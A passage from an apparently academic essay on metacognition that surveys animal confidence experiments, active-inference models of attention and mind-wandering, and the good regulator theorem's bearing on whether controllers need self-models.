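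This conflicts with the injection result only if the frontal areas calculate confidence themselves. Miyamoto and colleagues suggest that these areas read it out from the memory process. In their experiment, activity in each frontal area was linked to activity in a different parietal area, and both parietal areas had been active during the same recognition test without bets. If the memory process already contains the confidence, silencing a frontal area would prevent the monkey from using that confidence to bet without affecting the confidence itself or the memory. The results might also differ because one experiment tested memory and the other perception.

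Proust cites an experiment in which Kepecs and colleagues had rats identify the main smell in a mixture and then wait several seconds for a reward. A rat could give up and start a new trial, so how long it waited indicated its confidence. The rats waited longer after correct choices than after errors, even when the mixture was the same, so they can't have been relying on a learned link between each mixture and its usual reward.

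This still doesn't require a separate monitor. In the first-order model from the previous section, the signal's average distance from zero is 1.29 after a correct choice and 0.53 after an error. An animal that waited in proportion to this distance would wait longer, on average, when it was right, using only the signal behind its choice.

### Feelings of certainty without concepts of mind

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that these animals have procedural metacognition. In her view, they monitor and control their own remembering and perceiving through feelings, such as certainty, without using concepts such as memory or belief. By contrast, a student who avoids history exams because she thinks she is bad at remembering dates uses conceptual metacognition.

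On Proust's account, animals learn from rewards and penalties and also from internal feedback about their own processing, such as how quickly an answer comes and how many rival answers come with it. Over many trials, the brain learns which of these cues tend to precede success. On a new trial, it compares the current cues with what it has learned to expect, and the difference produces a feeling. The animal then weighs this feeling along with what it could win or lose.

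Her evidence includes an experiment in which monkeys sorted patterns as sparse or dense. Each correct answer earned a token, but one error lost a monkey all its tokens. Before answering, a monkey could exchange its tokens for food, but this caused a delay, and it still had to sort the pattern afterward. The monkeys mostly made the exchange when they were uncertain. Dislike of a difficult pattern can't explain this, because the exchange didn't let them avoid the pattern.

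Proust separates metacognition from metarepresentation partly because of the cues that metacognition uses. A metarepresentation such as "I believe that the toy is in the left box" refers to the content of a belief. A feeling that comes from how quickly something is retrieved from memory need not refer to the toy, the box or the belief. The psychologist Asher Koriat has shown that even adults rely heavily on such cues when they judge whether they will remember something.

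She also cites experiments with children. In one, three-year-olds skipped difficult visual trials sensibly, and how well they did this was unrelated to how well they did on tests of whether they understood that people can have false beliefs. In another, children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then rated their confidence by pointing to one of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. Children aged 12 and 18 months also searched longer for a hidden toy when they had pointed to the right box, even though the experimenters had put the toy out of reach.

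Finally, Proust objects to settling the matter by definition. Nelson and Narens's definition of metacognition does not mention concepts. Anyone who insists that the word must mean thinking about thoughts rules out metacognition in animals before looking at the evidence.

Proust is probably right about the definition, and the experiments with children show that they can monitor usefully before they can reliably say how certain they are. The experiments are weaker evidence that the children were monitoring their own minds, because skeptics also expect children to search or skip sensibly before they can describe what they know.

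### Carruthers and the odds of a reward

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, the best-known of these doubters, argues that people learn about their own attitudes by using the same ability they use to work out what others think. A woman may infer from her tone of voice and her reluctance to phone her brother that she is angry with him, much as a friend would. If Carruthers is right, a creature that can't attribute beliefs to others can't attribute them to itself either. Proust (2009), in *Overlooking metacognitive experience*, accepts that people sometimes interpret themselves this way, but replies that Carruthers has not ruled out metacognition that relies on experience alone.

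Carruthers explains the animals' behaviour as choice under uncertainty. The rewards in Miyamoto and colleagues' experiment show how this might work. After a high bet, one monkey received 0.8 ml of liquid for a correct answer and nothing for an error. After a low bet, it received 0.6 ml or 0.5 ml. If $p$ is the probability that its answer was right, and the wait after a failed high bet doesn't matter, it should bet high when

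$$0.8p>0.6p+0.5(1-p),\quad\text{that is, when } p>0.71$$

The probability $p$ could represent either how reliable the monkey's memory is, a fact about the monkey, or how likely a high bet is to be rewarded, a fact about the world. The best choice is the same either way. For the other monkey, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.44, so to get the most liquid it should have bet high even when guessing blindly between the two options. But it bet low fairly often, presumably because it disliked the wait. Its bets therefore depended on the consequences of being wrong as well as on its confidence.

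In 2012 Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that an uncertain animal feels bad about possibly missing a reward, not about possibly making a mistake. Proust replies that neurons in the rats' frontal cortex predicted whether the choice was correct, and that their activity did not simply reflect expected reward. But if every correct answer earns the same reward, the chance of being right equals the chance of being rewarded, so the experimenter has to vary the reward to separate the two. In experiments on people, changing the payment alters which questions they are willing to answer but not which answers they are more confident about. The monkeys with tokens took uncertainty and possible losses into account, although a careful enough estimate of future food could perhaps explain their behaviour.

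Curiosity is harder to explain by food alone. Some animals will give up part of a reward to find out a few seconds early whether it is coming, although finding out doesn't make it any more likely. Carruthers explains this with "basic questioning", a desire-like attitude whose content is a question, such as what is in the box. An animal can want the answer without having the concept of knowledge. Proust welcomes this as a step toward her own view, since it makes information rewarding in itself. She asks how a curious animal detects that information is missing, and whether it compares its uncertainty with some threshold. If it does, basic questioning may be the same thing as procedural metacognition.

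Carruthers also objects that counting internal prediction and monitoring as metacognition would trivialise the idea, because the motor system does both and catching a ball would then be metacognitive. Proust replies that metacognition regulates activities that aim at information. Someone about to jump a ditch, by contrast, usually wonders whether she can jump it, not whether she knows enough about it. Proust adds that metacognition regulates through conscious feelings, which the agent can follow or ignore.

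The restriction to activities aimed at information seems reasonable, but the appeal to consciousness is less secure. Proust argues that monkeys and rats probably have conscious feelings because their brains have structures similar to those in humans, and because feelings would let them compare risks, rewards and certainty on a common scale. But the opt-out tests measure only what the animal does. Hampton (2019) thinks that some metacognition in monkeys is based on introspection of private mental states, which would support Proust, although private information can affect a choice without being conscious.

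### A difficult question or an uncertain animal

Langland-Hassan discusses the psychologist Josef Perner's objection that a monkey declining a test may have judged the test difficult without judging anything about itself. A test's difficulty depends on who is taking it, just as the heat of a room depends on who is in it, but people don't count "this room is hot" as a thought about one's own mind. Training the monkey on one kind of test and trying it on another doesn't answer the objection, because both kinds can seem difficult.

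Proust's 2013 theory used two accumulators. One gathers evidence for each answer, and the other adjusts how much evidence the animal requires, based on past successes and failures. Langland-Hassan points out that the second could just as well be tracking how difficult a question can be before it is no longer worth answering. He also questions her claim that the feelings represent neural properties instead of the content of thoughts. If the model is defined by its computations, it could run on something other than neurons, so it can't essentially represent neural properties.

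In 2019 Proust came close to accepting Perner's description. She wrote that people experience metacognitive feelings as a relation to a current task, such as "this is difficult", in contrast to "I am really good at that". She can still call the feeling metacognitive because it regulates remembering or perceiving. But then the animal doesn't need to represent itself as the one who is uncertain.

Langland-Hassan suggests a way to keep the animal experiments relevant. Some philosophers hold that people usually learn what they believe by considering the world. For example, a woman who is asked whether she believes it is raining looks outside and says yes if it is. This method doesn't explain how she knows when she has no opinion, because she can't learn that from the weather. She could instead conclude that she doesn't know from finding the question very hard to answer. The monkey would be able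 to notice the difficulty, and a person who also has the concept of knowledge could draw the conclusion as well.

Proust dismisses this kind of self-knowledge as shallow and purely verbal. Langland-Hassan asks what deeper self-knowledge would allow someone to do. Proust mentions resisting impulses and rejecting what doesn't fit one's values, but Langland-Hassan thinks competing desires and changing evidence could explain both. His question also applies to valuation control, since an agent might revise a habit because one desire outweighs another, without representing herself as having habits.

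Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, agrees that feelings such as fluency, the ease with which people process something, help to guide thought, but argues that they do so only when people take them to be about their own mental states. In her main example, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall six or 12 occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled 12 had more evidence that they were assertive but rated themselves less assertive than those who recalled six, apparently because thinking of 12 was difficult. The effect disappeared when the experimenters told people that background music was making recall harder.

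The people in this experiment clearly interpreted the difficulty, but it is not surprising that they thought about themselves, because they had been asked about their own character. Another of Nagel's examples fits Proust's view better. People normally rate a statement as more likely to be true if it is in a clearer colour. After brief training in which the statements in clearer colours were false, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, even when the ease came from having seen a statement before. They didn't report noticing that colour had influenced them. Nagel compares this to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food. The cat doesn't need a belief about its own mind to learn this, and people may not need one to learn what ease indicates.

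Nagel also describes a case in which the brain takes account of its own reliability without any monitor. When people judge an object's size by sight and touch, they give more weight to the more precise sense. If the errors of the two senses are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_t$, the best weight for vision is

$$w_v=\frac{1/\sigma_v^2}{1/\sigma_v^2+1/\sigma_t^2}$$

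If vision has an error of 1 mm and touch an error of 2 mm, vision should get 80% of the weight when combining the two. If dim light raises the visual error to 4 mm, its weight should fall to 20%. Nagel reports that the brain comes close to this ideal. It may do so automatically, because a blurred image activates a wider spread of neurons and so has less influence on the result. This involves no feeling of uncertainty and doesn't require a second process to inspect the first. An animal's sensitivity to its own uncertainty is therefore not enough to show that it has a monitor.

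### When the monitor is the thing it monitors

The philosopher Michael Anderson and the computer scientist Don Perlis use a version of Nelson and Narens's definition in which a component monitors and controls either another cognitive component or itself. Proust's 2013 definition requires one subsystem to evaluate or represent another, so it excludes a component that monitors and controls only itself.

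One of their programs shows how a component can monitor itself. It reasons from a store of statements, and if the store contains both a statement and its denial, the program adds a statement recording the contradiction and the time. It can then avoid using either conflicting statement. The record represents the program's own state, but the program keeps it in the same store as the other statements and uses the same process to reason from it. Other systems they have built monitor themselves without such explicit records.

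Anderson and Perlis also require little of a representation. Something represents a target, on their account, if the system uses it to guide its actions toward that target. A confidence signal that a monkey uses to regulate its remembering would therefore represent its memory, even if the monkey has no concept of memory. Animals can qualify as metacognitive more easily under this definition, but metacognition is then much weaker evidence for a separate control level, because a single component can satisfy the definition.

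The muscimol experiment supports the claim that there is a separate monitoring process, though not conclusively if the frontal areas only read out confidence. To count as a separate control level, the monitor must also have its own target and correct departures from it. The monkeys' bets regulated how much liquid they got, but nothing in the experiment shows that they were trying to keep their memory at a certain standard. Whether an agent represents itself is a separate question from both. Anderson and Perlis's program has a record of its own contradictions without a second reasoning process, while the movement loop that worked against people's plans in the rotated-cursor experiment had its own target but did not represent who was moving.

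A test of control would let a monkey decide how long to study a picture before a memory test. If the experimenters made the picture harder to remember, and the monkey studied it just long enough to restore its usual confidence, it would be regulating its own memory much as Nelson and Narens's student does. It might still be doing so only for the reward, which would make remembering the picture a subgoal of an ordinary plan. If the monkey kept studying to the same level of confidence when better memory no longer earned it anything, that would be stronger evidence of a separate target.

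## Nested predictive models of attention and mental action

Researchers have used a framework called active inference to model agents that regulate their own attention mathematically, much as Nelson and Narens's student regulates her memory. The framework treats perception, action and self-monitoring as the same kind of prediction. If that is right, a control level for the self might be one more layer, built like those below it.

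### Perceiving and acting with one model

An agent in active inference has a generative model, which is a model of how its observations arise from states of the world that it can't observe directly. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, explain how the agent uses it. The agent has beliefs $q(s)$ about the hidden state $s$. When it receives an observation $o$, it adjusts these beliefs to reduce a quantity called variational free energy:

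$$F = D_{KL}[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)] - E_{q(s)}[\ln p(o\mid s)]$$

The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior expectations, $p(s)$. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new beliefs account for the observation. An agent that maximised accuracy alone would adjust its beliefs to fit noise in its observations.

Suppose a woman expects her bath to be 38°C, with a variance of 4, but it feels like 42°C, with a variance of 1. Weighting each source by its precision (one divided by its variance), as people do when they combine sight and touch, gives a best estimate of 41.2°C. If her hand is numb and the variance of the temperature she feels rises to 4, the two sources get equal weight and the estimate falls to 40°C. Precision therefore determines how far a signal changes her beliefs, and active inference usually treats attention as the control of precision.

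She can also reduce the mismatch by acting. If she keeps expecting a bath of 38°C and adds cold water, the observation will come to match her expectation. A goal, in this framework, is something the agent expects to observe and then brings about. Powers's loops also hold a perception near a reference value, but an agent in active inference can plan as well. It gives each plan a score called expected free energy. A plan scores better if it should lead to observations the agent prefers, reduce the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state, or teach the agent more about how its observations arise.

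Attention can be part of such a plan. When each eye views a different picture, people usually see the two alternate instead of blend. Whyte and colleagues describe a model by Parr and others in which the agent can attend to only one picture at a time. Its uncertainty about the other picture grows until switching would be more informative than staying, and then it switches. The agent has beliefs about where it is attending, but it chooses where to attend much as it might choose where to look. The explanation doesn't need a further level that monitors the agent.

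### Two ways to add a level

In a hierarchical model, the states inferred at one level serve as observations for the level above and as expectations for the level below. In one of Whyte and colleagues' simulations, the lower level infers each tone as it comes, while the upper level infers whether the sequence contains an odd one out. Both levels model sounds, so an agent could have many more levels of this kind and still have no model of itself.

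The second way to stack models is to add a level that infers the settings of the model below, such as its precision. If the lower level estimates the temperature of a bath, the higher one might estimate how reliable the hand's sense of temperature is. Researchers call this "parametric depth", and it gives the agent a small self-model. Burnston's objection to a continuous chain from beliefs to muscles mainly concerns the first kind of stacking. The second kind raises the question of whether the brain needs a separate mechanism to estimate its own precision, since it seems to weight vision and touch by precision automatically.

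### Beliefs about beliefs

*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) defines metacognition as having beliefs about beliefs and examines what this requires of a physical system. The paper calls any object with a boundary a "particle", whether a molecule or a person. Everything outside the boundary is external ($\eta$) and everything inside is internal ($\mu$). The boundary ($b$) has two parts. Sensory states ($s$) affect the internal states, which don't directly affect them. Active states ($a$) affect the external states, which don't directly affect them. In a person, these are roughly the sense organs and the muscles. Strictly, the symbols stand for whole histories of states over time.

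| Kind of system | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Particle | $\eta \perp \mu \mid b$ | Given the boundary, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other |
| Cognitive particle | $Q_{\mu}(\eta)=P(\eta\mid s,a)$ | The internal states encode what the boundary indicates about the outside world |
| Metacognitive particle | $\mu^{(2)}$ encodes a belief $Q_{\mu^{(2)}}(\mu^{(1)})$ | Some internal states encode beliefs about other internal states, which themselves encode beliefs about the world |
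| Active metacognitive particle | $Q_{\mu^{(2)}}(\mu^{(1)})=P(\mu^{(1)}\mid s^{(2)},a^{(2)})$, and $a^{(2)}$ affects $\mu^{(1)}$ | The higher states have a boundary of their own, through which they sense and change the lower ones |

A boundary that satisfies the first condition is called a Markov blanket. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution that some state encodes. It requires neither concepts nor consciousness, so this kind of metacognition requires much less than metarepresentation does.

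Mental action requires the second boundary, which creates a particle inside the particle. The outer particle's beliefs serve as the inner particle's surroundings. Suppose the outer particle's belief about the bath is Gaussian, with a mean and a precision. The inner particle has beliefs about both numbers and can act to raise the precision, which amounts to attention.

The line between passive and active metacognition is less clear than it appears in the table. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define the passive kind as one in which higher states can influence lower ones only through their shared boundary with the world. But in the equations for their passive example, the higher states influence the lower ones directly. They also cite a simulation by Hesp and others as passive. According to Whyte and colleagues, the higher level in that simulation infers from the success of the agent's plans whether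 things are going well or badly, and this changes how much the agent relies on its planning. As a result, the agent performs better when the rewards in a task reverse. A self-estimate can therefore improve behaviour without choosing among mental actions or having a target of its own.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use the active kind to explain the sense of agency. They borrow the example of a fish that can infer its own movements only from their effects. To us it looks as though the fish hunts for food, but the fish believes that the water happens to carry food to its mouth. A second level could represent how the fish's internal states are related to its movements. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose to measure the strength of the sense of agency by the information that each gives about the other, according to the higher level:

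$$D_{KL}\left[Q(\mu^{(1)},a^{(1)})\,\|\,Q(\mu^{(1)})\,Q(a^{(1)})\right]$$

Suppose the higher level assigns equal probability to the agent intending to move its hand left or right, and the hand goes the intended way 90% of the time. The measure is 0.53 bits. If the hand moved at random, it would be zero. But if the higher level assigns 99% probability to "left", the measure falls to about 0.02 bits, although the hand follows the intention as reliably as before. The measure implies that an agent that knew exactly what it was trying to do would have almost no sense of agency, which seems wrong. Averaging over many occasions would avoid this result, but the measure would then describe how much control the agent thinks it has in general.

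The same construction allows particles within particles to any depth. Each extra level has to improve the agent's predictions enough to justify its added complexity. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa therefore expect a finite number of levels and conjecture that the innermost one, the "cognitive core", is never the object of a further belief. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, suggest a related limit. They think that introspective attention can make a person aware of a perception as a representation, but that beliefs about what one is doing have to remain "transparent", meaning that the person doesn't experience them as representations. The limit on the cognitive core depends on monitoring taking place at a further level. Anderson and Perlis's program monitors itself without one, by recording its own contradictions in the store it reasons from.

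### Noticing that the mind has wandered

*Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known simulation of this kind. The agent has to keep its attention on a series of tones with occasional oddballs, but its attention sometimes drifts.

| Level | What it infers | What its state controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Which tone is playing | The agent's expectations about what it will hear |
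| 2. Attention | Whether the agent is focused or distracted | The precision of the sounds at level 1 |
| 3. Meta-awareness | Whether awareness of attention is high or low | The precision of the evidence about attention at level 2 |

A cycle begins with the agent focused, so the tones have high precision. The agent's model allows its attention to slip now and then, and when this happens, the precision of the tones falls. At first the agent still believes it is focused. Once it infers that it is distracted, it selects a mental action that returns it to the task, because it prefers to be focused.

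Level 3 affects how soon the agent notices. In models like this one, precision works as an exponent on the evidence. Suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that it is focused, and each observation favours "distracted" by three to one. After $n$ observations with precision $\gamma$, the odds that it is distracted are

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^{\gamma n}$$

The odds are even when $\gamma n=2$. This takes one observation at a precision of 2 and four at a precision of 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, but the simulation behaved similarly. According to Whyte and colleagues, the agent stayed distracted for longer when meta-awareness was low. In that state it noticed the lapse only when an oddball came, because the unexpected tone caused a prediction error large enough to change its beliefs at every level.

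Level 2 does well on the own-target test because it has a preferred state of attention, detects departures from it and corrects them. But this preference represents the task instruction, so it could be a subgoal of an ordinary plan. In Whyte and colleagues' account, level 3 has no preference and chooses no actions. It works more like the sensitivity setting on a smoke alarm, which affects how soon the alarm goes off but has no target of its own.

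Another simulation shows how little this third level needs to do. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) simulates how an agent would behave if it were very aware of its emotional states, but sets the precision by hand instead of adding a third level to infer it. The precision may matter a great deal for behaviour, but setting it by hand provides no evidence for a mechanism that adjusts it.

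Later work expands the role of the third level. In *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* (2024), Sandved-Smith lets the agent infer its own degree of meta-awareness, to model meditators who report being aware of awareness itself. He acknowledges that matching experiences to parameters might look like "mathematical story telling". He replies that the parameters constrain one another, so a claim about one has consequences for the rest, and that the finished model can predict behaviour and brain activity. The constraints rule out careless stories, but a coherent model can still be false. The predictions would be strong support if they came true.

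### What closes the loop when nothing moves?

These simulations assume that an agent chooses mental actions much as it chooses bodily ones. Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, explains why this is not obvious. On the active inference account, a woman who raises her arm predicts the feeling of a raised arm. Her muscles make the prediction true, and receptors in the arm confirm it. When she adds 2 and 3 in her head, she doesn't need to move a muscle, and no sense organ registers the answer. The brain also has no receptors for sensing itself. So it is unclear what her prediction acts on and what she can check it against.

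Metzinger answers that the whole loop runs inside the brain. The command changes effective connectivity, the influence that parts of the brain have on one another. The goal is epistemic value, or an expected gain in knowledge. The feedback comes from the brain's existing models, as when a memory becomes clearer or the answer to a sum comes to mind. He also proposes an "epistemic agent model", a conscious model of oneself as someone who knows things and can find out more. For example, a woman looking for a lemon on a table expects that there is a lemon, that it will soon look clearer, and that she herself will see it. The last expectation comes from her epistemic agent model.

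Metzinger suggests that for thinking, as opposed to attending, mind-wandering constantly supplies possible mental actions, and that the person sometimes pursues one. He compares people to sleepwalkers who occasionally wake and take control, and estimates that they control their own minds for about a third of conscious life. The sign of control is being able to stop, which a person can't do during a daydream, often because she doesn't know she is having one.

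Metzinger's loop would work without muscles or sense organs, but it may also work without the self-model. He leaves three possibilities open:

- The self-model may have no effect on anything.
- It may be what makes mental control possible.
- Control may begin without it, and the self-model may appear only at the end, perhaps giving the person the ability to stop.

He thought the evidence available in 2017 wasn't enough to decide between them. He also warned against settling the matter with Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem", according to which a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem requires only that the regulator's states correspond systematically to the system's states, so it doesn't imply that an agent needs a separate, explicit self-model to regulate its own knowledge.

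Metzinger predicts that blocking access to the self-model should set off mind-wandering, and that restoring predictive control should end an episode of mind-wandering or make a sleeper realise that she is dreaming. If the first prediction came true, it would count against the view that the self-model does nothing, unless the procedure had simply disturbed attention.

He also raises a problem with treating mental action as active inference. A second boundary inside the brain seems to create a small inner agent, a "bubble in the bubble", whose behaviour also needs explaining. This regress is especially direct for attention. If attending means controlling precision, and starting to attend is a mental action, then something must control the precision of that action too. Metzinger thinks his account of stray thoughts avoids the regress for thinking, but he has no equivalent account for attention.

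The nested particles of 2024 have just the kind of boundaries that worried him. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa point out that one can multiply the beliefs of all the levels together. With two levels, the result is

$$Q(\eta,\mu^{(1)})=Q_{\mu^{(1)}}(\eta)\,Q_{\mu^{(2)}}(\mu^{(1)})$$

In a later paper, Sandved-Smith uses this product to argue that there is no separate inner observer, because a single distribution contains everything. But one can write down the product whether or not any part of the brain uses it. It shows that the levels' beliefs are compatible with a unified experience, but does not explain what would unify them.

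Metzinger also considers abandoning the idea of mental action altogether. Adults tell small children that they could have behaved differently, long before the children have much self-control. Children may absorb this idea between the ages of two and four, before they form lasting memories of their lives. As adults, they would then feel that they had always been in control of their minds. Metzinger doesn't commit himself to this view, but it illustrates why a convincing experience of mental control is weak evidence for a control level.

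### Mental actions as ordinary plans

Pezzulo (2018) offers a simpler answer in *The Problem of Mental Action*, a commentary with the same title as Metzinger's paper. He treats mental actions like other actions that gather information. Someone about to leave a flat and lock the keys inside can close the door at once, go through her luggage in her mind, or walk round the rooms again, and a single planner can compare all three options.

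Suppose there is a 10% chance that she has left something behind, which would cost her an hour. Closing the door has an expected cost of 6 minutes. A mental check takes 1 minute and catches 70% of forgotten items, so its expected cost is

$$1+0.1\times 0.3\times 60=2.8\text{ minutes}$$

Walking round takes 5 minutes and catches everything, so the mental check is best. If she were in a hurry while packing and the chance were 50%, the mental check would take 10 minutes on average and she should walk round.

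To make this comparison, she has to know that her memory catches 70% of forgotten items. Pezzulo says a full theory would need this kind of self-model, covering how a mental action would change the agent's own beliefs. In the example, however, the planning loop uses the self-model as one more fact, and her target is still to leave with her luggage. Michael Graziano's theory that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of attention raises a similar question about where the self-model belongs.

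### One more layer of the same kind?

Other models produce much the same cycle of mind-wandering and return as the 2021 simulation without its three levels, so the fact that minds wander and return is not in itself evidence for those levels. *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (2025) describes a neural network with one setting that determines whether expectations or sensory input dominates. When the network's average prediction error has been low for a while, the setting tends to switch towards expectations, and the network drifts into something like mind-wandering. When the error gets too high, the setting tends to switch back. This resembles a thermostat with two thresholds, and the network returns to the task without inferring that it had left it.

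*Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the network can't explain how people become aware that their minds have wandered, and suggests adding a mechanism that infers the network's own state. *Awareness of being* (Idei and colleagues, 2026) presents a related model that applies "meta-attention" to the same kind of setting. It suggests that meta-attention might be one ingredient of a system that models its own capacity for knowing, but calls the connection speculative.

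Kavi, Friedman and Patow (2026), in *Recognizing Mind Wandering*, separate noticing from returning. Their model also has three layers, but they divide the work differently. The first simulates activity in large brain networks, and the second infers which thoughts are causing it, such as the feeling of the breath or a list of pending tasks. In the third, one thought at a time can occupy a limited workspace, while a separate monitor keeps track of attention. A lapse counts as recognised only if

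$$m>m_{\text{rest}}\quad\text{and}\quad q\ge\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $m$ is the clarity of monitoring, $m_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value and $q$ is the probability the agent gives to having lost its focus on the breath. The simulated meditator can realise that her mind has wandered while the distraction still occupies the workspace. She can also return to the breath without ever having noticed that she left it.

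| Model | What brings attention back | What noticing does |
|---|---|---|
| Sandved-Smith and colleagues | The agent chooses to refocus | Leads to the choice |
| *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* | High prediction error changes one setting | The model doesn't include it |
| Kavi and colleagues | A timed transition, which recognition can influence | Makes it easier to leave the current state and influences the return |

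Kavi and colleagues cite evidence that people's attention can wander and return several times before they notice a lapse. This fits their model and the neural network better than an account in which every return depends on noticing. It also suggests that the control of attention can work while awareness of it fails, which would be a dissociation in one direction. But they built the four phases of their cycle into the model, so the simulation shows how noticing and returning could occur separately, not that they do. The monitor also depends on the thoughts inferred by the second layer, so there is little reason to think it has separate information.

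Whyte and colleagues accept that researchers can almost always write several models that fit the same data. They see this as an advantage because researchers can then compare the models statistically. But this comparison needs data, and Sandved-Smith and colleagues left fitting their model to human data for future work. Whyte and colleagues call the 2021 simulation a "computational conceptual analysis", which clarifies an idea before anyone can test it. *Metacognitive Feelings*, a review of the wider field, similarly describes it as a proof of concept.

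Researchers have fitted simpler models of precision to data. In one task, people tapped along with their own heartbeat, first normally and then while holding their breath. In the best-fitting model, healthy people gave bodily signals more precision while holding their breath, but patients with disorders such as depression and anxiety did not. Whyte and colleagues report that a larger preregistered study replicated the finding. These results are good evidence that people adjust precision and that the adjustment can fail. But the model had no higher level to make the adjustment, so they don't show that people have one.

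The theory of metacognitive particles is further from being tested. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa haven't yet worked out the exact conditions under which a system has the beliefs they describe, and they say this must come before any simulations. In principle, researchers could look for nested boundaries in brain recordings. Kavi and colleagues are more cautious about their own layers. They say the nested outlines in their diagram show how the ideas are organised and are not established boundaries.

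Finding such boundaries would still not establish a semi-hierarchy, because in the nested equations the inner particle senses and changes only the level directly below it, as in a strict hierarchy. The lower level could keep perceiving and acting if the inner one failed, but the inner one would lose all contact with the world if the lower one failed. The inner level would therefore pass the test of failing alone but not the test of running alone. This arrangement also fits poorly with Proust's example of a loud noise, which can interrupt a person's plans whatever her higher levels are doing.

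The formalism has a natural place for Proust's third level. In Sandved-Smith's later model, the agent can make inferences about how strongly it holds its preferences, as well as about its attention. A lawyer modelled this way could infer that promotion has too much influence on her plans and reduce its weight. But this judgement requires the higher level to have preferences about her preferences. A modeller can write these in, as Sandved-Smith and colleagues did with the preference for being focused. If another level sets them instead, the same question arises about where that level's preferences come from. Evidence for valuation control would have to come from people whose preferences change in ways that a planner with fixed preferences can't predict, and a model with the extra level would have to predict those changes better than one without it.

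## Networks that model their own attention

An agent that regulates its own attention or values is controlling part of itself. If every good controller needs a model of what it controls, such an agent needs a self-model. The usual support for this premise is a 1970 theorem, but the theorem proves much less than its title suggests, and Metzinger warned against using it to settle the matter. Artificial agents built with and without a model of their own attention provide better evidence.

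### What a good regulator has to be

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator whose responses, together with the state of a system, determine an outcome. They counted the regulator as successful if the outcome varied as little as possible, which they measured by its entropy:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a caretaker has three ways to respond to the weather, with these effects on a room:

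| Weather | Turn on the heater | Do nothing | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Too cold | Too cold |
| Mild | Too hot | Comfortable | Comfortable |
| Hot | Too hot | Too hot | Comfortable |

The caretaker can keep the room comfortable every day by using the heater in cold weather and opening the window in hot weather. On mild days he can open the window or do nothing. If he used the heater on half of the mild days, and all three kinds of weather were equally common, the room would be too hot one day in six and the entropy would rise from 0 to 0.65 bits.

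The proof generalises this example. If two responses to the same state lead to different outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by shifting toward the response whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a function of the system's state, $r=h(s)$.

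"Model" means only that here. A caretaker who opens the window on both mild and hot days is a model of the weather, although he treats the two alike. A caretaker who tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to open the window keeps the room just as comfortable but is not a model. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex", so by their definition some good regulators are not models.

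In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that the theorem counts a regulator as a model even if it simply copies the system's state as its output. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes this state directly, so it never has to infer it. Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator only indirect evidence of the state, so that its best response depends on the probabilities the evidence supports. But this shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had calculated these probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also allows for randomness in the outcome.

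His stronger repair adds a memory. Suppose the caretaker reads a forecast in the morning but learns only in the afternoon whether he has to heat a room, dry washing or water a garden. He wants to remember as little as possible and still make the best choice for any job. If the possible jobs are varied enough, two forecasts $x$ and $x'$ can leave him with the same memory $M$ only if they imply the same probabilities for the weather $S$:

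$$M(x)=M(x')\iff P(S\mid x)=P(S\mid x')$$

His memory must now contain those probabilities in some form, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. The result depends on him choosing optimally, receiving information in stages, being penalized for using memory, and facing a wide range of possible jobs.

Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and the 1970 theorem define "internal model" so loosely that systems without one satisfy the definition.

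More recent results infer a world model from an agent's performance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which an outsider can reconstruct from the agent's goals and choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of a partly random environment. These are stronger results about behaviour, but information that an outsider can extract from an agent's choices need not exist as a separate component inside the agent.

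### Why this doesn't yield a self-model

The models in these theorems represent the system being controlled or the environment, not the agent. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that this remains true even when an agent regulates its own internal state, such as its temperature. They start with a set $R$ of acceptable combinations of agent state $x$ and environment state $y$, chosen so that once the pair is in $R$ it never leaves. An observer can then treat an agent in state $x$ as believing that the environment is in one of the states

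$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\}$$

These attributed beliefs change sensibly as the agent receives new information. But the model depends partly on how the observer interprets the agent, and it can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, yet it satisfies the theorem if it keeps the door open.

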